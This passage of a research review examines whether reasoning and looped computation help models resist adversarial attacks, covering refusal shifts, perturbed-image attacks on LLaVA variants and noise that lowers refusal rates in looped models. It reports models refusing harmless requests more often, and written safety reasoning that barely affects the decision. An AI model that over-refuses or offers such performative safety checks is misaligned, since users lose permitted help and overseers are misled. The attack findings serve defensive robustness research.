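Turning reasoning on changed the majority decision for at most 30% of prompts in any group, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three models complied more often and one refused more often. Reasoning therefore shifted the balance between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, without making the models better at telling the two apart.

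The written reasoning was also a poor guide to when a decision was still open. It sometimes switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but in about 74% of these switches, at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. The text can therefore look like a careful check of the rules when the outcome is nearly fixed.

Ri and colleagues show that a model can write out a safety check that has little effect on its decision. Their models were smaller than OpenAI's and trained differently, so the results don't refute o1's improved resistance to known jailbreaks.

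### Reasoning about altered images

Reasoning helped o1 less with altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on 200 photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255 that other researchers had designed to fool different models. Raising the reasoning effort to its highest level reduced the share of images the model misclassified from 46% to 39%.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis. It predicts that extra computation adds more robustness when the training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. A model trained on perturbed images can still recognise parts of a new one and reason about them, but a model without such training may have nothing useful to reason about. In one of their examples, a standard vision-language model described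 a perturbed photograph of a water bird as a person swimming. Given only that description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet misclassified the bird at both low and high reasoning effort.

Vision-language models have an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors for the language model to process. McDonald and colleagues compared three related models:

- LLaVA had no adversarial training.
- FARE-LLaVA had the same design but an image encoder fine-tuned on perturbed images.
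- Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training both when its encoder learned from images and when the whole model learned to follow instructions.

In the first comparison, a white-box attack altered an image until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's colour, shape or texture. The researchers defended the model by instructing it to trust a sentence in the prompt over the image, and they added computation by repeating that sentence. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed, out of a maximum of 100.

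| Model | Attack bound | No instruction | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the attack never broke Delta2-LLaVA within 100 steps. At 64/255, the defence multiplied the number of steps needed to break the model by about 2.5 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only by 1.4 for FARE-LLaVA and 1.2 for LLaVA. This fits the hypothesis that models that are more robust to begin with gain more from the defence.

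The improvement from adding a repeated sentence to the prompt isn't evidence for iteration, because a longer prompt gives the model more text to process but no further sequential steps. In the published example, the sentence describes a round soccer ball, which reveals the answer to a question about shape. For Delta2-LLaVA, two thirds of the improvement came from including the sentence once and a third from repeating it.

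McDonald and colleagues then used the same 200 photographs as Zaremba and colleagues and asked the models either to answer immediately or to describe the image first. Describing the image adds sequential steps because each new word depends on the words before it. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 30 possible answers.

| Model | Clean, immediate | Clean, with reasoning | Perturbed, immediate | Perturbed, with reasoning |
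|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

Reasoning added 9.5 and 11 points on perturbed images for the two models with adversarial training, and 6.5 points for LLaVA. The researchers consider only the first two gains statistically significant. But the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is just six photographs, so this test alone is weak evidence that the size of the gain depends on initial robustness. Two much larger models without adversarial training add some support, gaining 0.5 and 5 points on perturbed images when choosing from 1,000 possible answers.

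Reasoning helped the adversarially trained models about as much on clean photographs as on perturbed ones. It seems to have improved their classification in general, while adversarial training kept the perturbed images recognisable enough for reasoning to help. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with the fine-tuned one raised accuracy on perturbed images by 18 points before any reasoning, almost twice what reasoning then added.

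McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern with InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning per image significantly improved its accuracy on the perturbed photographs only after they had fine-tuned its encoder on perturbed images. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

However, models that were more robust to begin with didn't always gain more from longer reasoning. Some fine-tuning settings made InternVL more accurate on perturbed images with almost no reasoning, but longer reasoning then added less. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible improvement. Their hypothesis may therefore hold best for models that are partly robust and still have room to improve.

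### More steps or better use of instructions

The two explanations overlap because applying an instruction takes computation, but they lead to different predictions for prompts without the instruction. If extra steps stabilise an answer by themselves, longer reasoning should still help. If they help the model find and apply a rule, most of the benefit should disappear. An experiment could test this by comparing short and long reasoning, each with and without the instruction in the prompt.

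The results so far suggest that extra reasoning helps models resist attacks by letting them apply rules, at least for text. The clearest gains came when a prompt marked some text as untrusted, so the model could resist the attack by checking where an instruction came from. The rule doesn't have to be in the prompt, because o1 also improved against known jailbreaks by relying on policies it had learned in training. Extra reasoning helped little when the rule was unclear.

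An experiment by McDonald and colleagues shows that an instruction can also help without extra reasoning. They wrote the beginning of a model's answer and measured how hard it was for an attacker to make the model continue with an insult. After 300 attack steps on Delta2-LLaVA, the attacker's loss was 12.4 without an instruction to disregard text in the image and 21.1 with it, so the instruction made the insult much less probable. The instruction made almost no difference for FARE-LLaVA, and the attack succeeded against LLaVA despite it. Without the prewritten beginning, the instruction had little effect.

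Written reasoning seems to work differently from a hidden state that settles into an attractor, where settling automatically reduces errors in the state, whatever the task. A reasoning model can leave the attacker's text in its context and still answer correctly, as long as it recognizes that it should disregard the text.

### Noise in looped language models

Looped language models do their extra steps on hidden states, without generating text. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of eight of them. Four versions of Ouro and a model called LoopUS receive the prompt only as the starting state. Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae start from a random state and receive the prompt again at every loop (input injection).

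The researchers added random noise to the starting state and compared each answer with the one the model gave without noise. In the table, 1 means the two answers have the same words in the same order. The noise sizes are multiples of the size of the starting state, and a dash marks a size they did not test.

| Model | Prompt supplied | Noise ×1 | Noise ×2 | Noise ×4 | Noise ×50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
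| Ouro-2.6B | At the start | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.00 | – |
| LoopUS | At the start | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Huginn | At every loop | – | – | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Parcae | At every loop | – | – | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Rec-OLMo | At every loop | – | – | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With noise four times as large as the state, Ouro and LoopUS produced broken text or fluent but off-topic text. The other three models gave broken, fluent and refusing answers at roughly their usual rates even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state.

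The difference follows from where the noise enters. In Ouro and LoopUS, the starting state holds the only copy of the prompt, so heavy noise destroys the question. The other models are trained to answer from any random starting state, and they receive the undamaged prompt again at every loop. They resemble the one-number loop with input injection, which removes an error in its starting state but keeps an error in its input. A fairer comparison would also add noise to the injected prompt, since an attacker who writes the prompt controls that part.

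Many of the prompts were harmful requests or jailbreak attempts. Adding noise twice the size of the state lowered Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate on the safety prompts from 73% to 25%, although the model still wrote mostly fluent text. Olszowiec and colleagues examined 73 answers that had replaced refusals and found that only 12 complied with the harmful request, or 4% of all 300 safety prompts. In many others, the model misread the request or started to reason without reaching an answer. In the two versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning, the same noise raised the refusal rate. Random noise therefore made refusals unreliable without making the models consistently harmful. An optimised attack could have a different effect.

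The three models with input injection offer little evidence about safety because they rarely refused in the first place. Without noise, Huginn refused 7% of the safety prompts, and the other two refused about 1%.

LoopUS was as fragile as Ouro, even though it can run up to 20 loops and its state settled on every set of prompts tested. The difference between its noisy and noise-free states grew nine- or tenfold over the loops.

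Noise also affected the signals that a halting rule might use. In Ouro-2.6B, fewer tokens passed the threshold for stopping, so the model would tend to run longer, whereas in LoopUS more tokens passed it. The heaviest noise made the Ouro models more confident in their next token even as their answers got much worse, so a rule that stops at high confidence would stop early on meaningless text.

Even without noise, the models didn't do noticeably more work on harder problems. The share of tokens whose state settled differed by less than three percentage points between the easiest and hardest of five levels of math problems. Running more loops could also lower accuracy. Ouro-1.4B predicted the next word of a prompt correctly 60.5% of the time at its best loop, but 58.0% after six loops, two more than it was trained with.

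Olszowiec and colleagues cite a finding by Ouro's developers that Ouro becomes safer with more loops, even beyond the four used in training. More loops could make a model safer while making it worse at predicting text. If the safety gain comes from more frequent refusals, the model may also refuse more harmless requests, as one model did when it reasoned in tests by Ri and colleagues.
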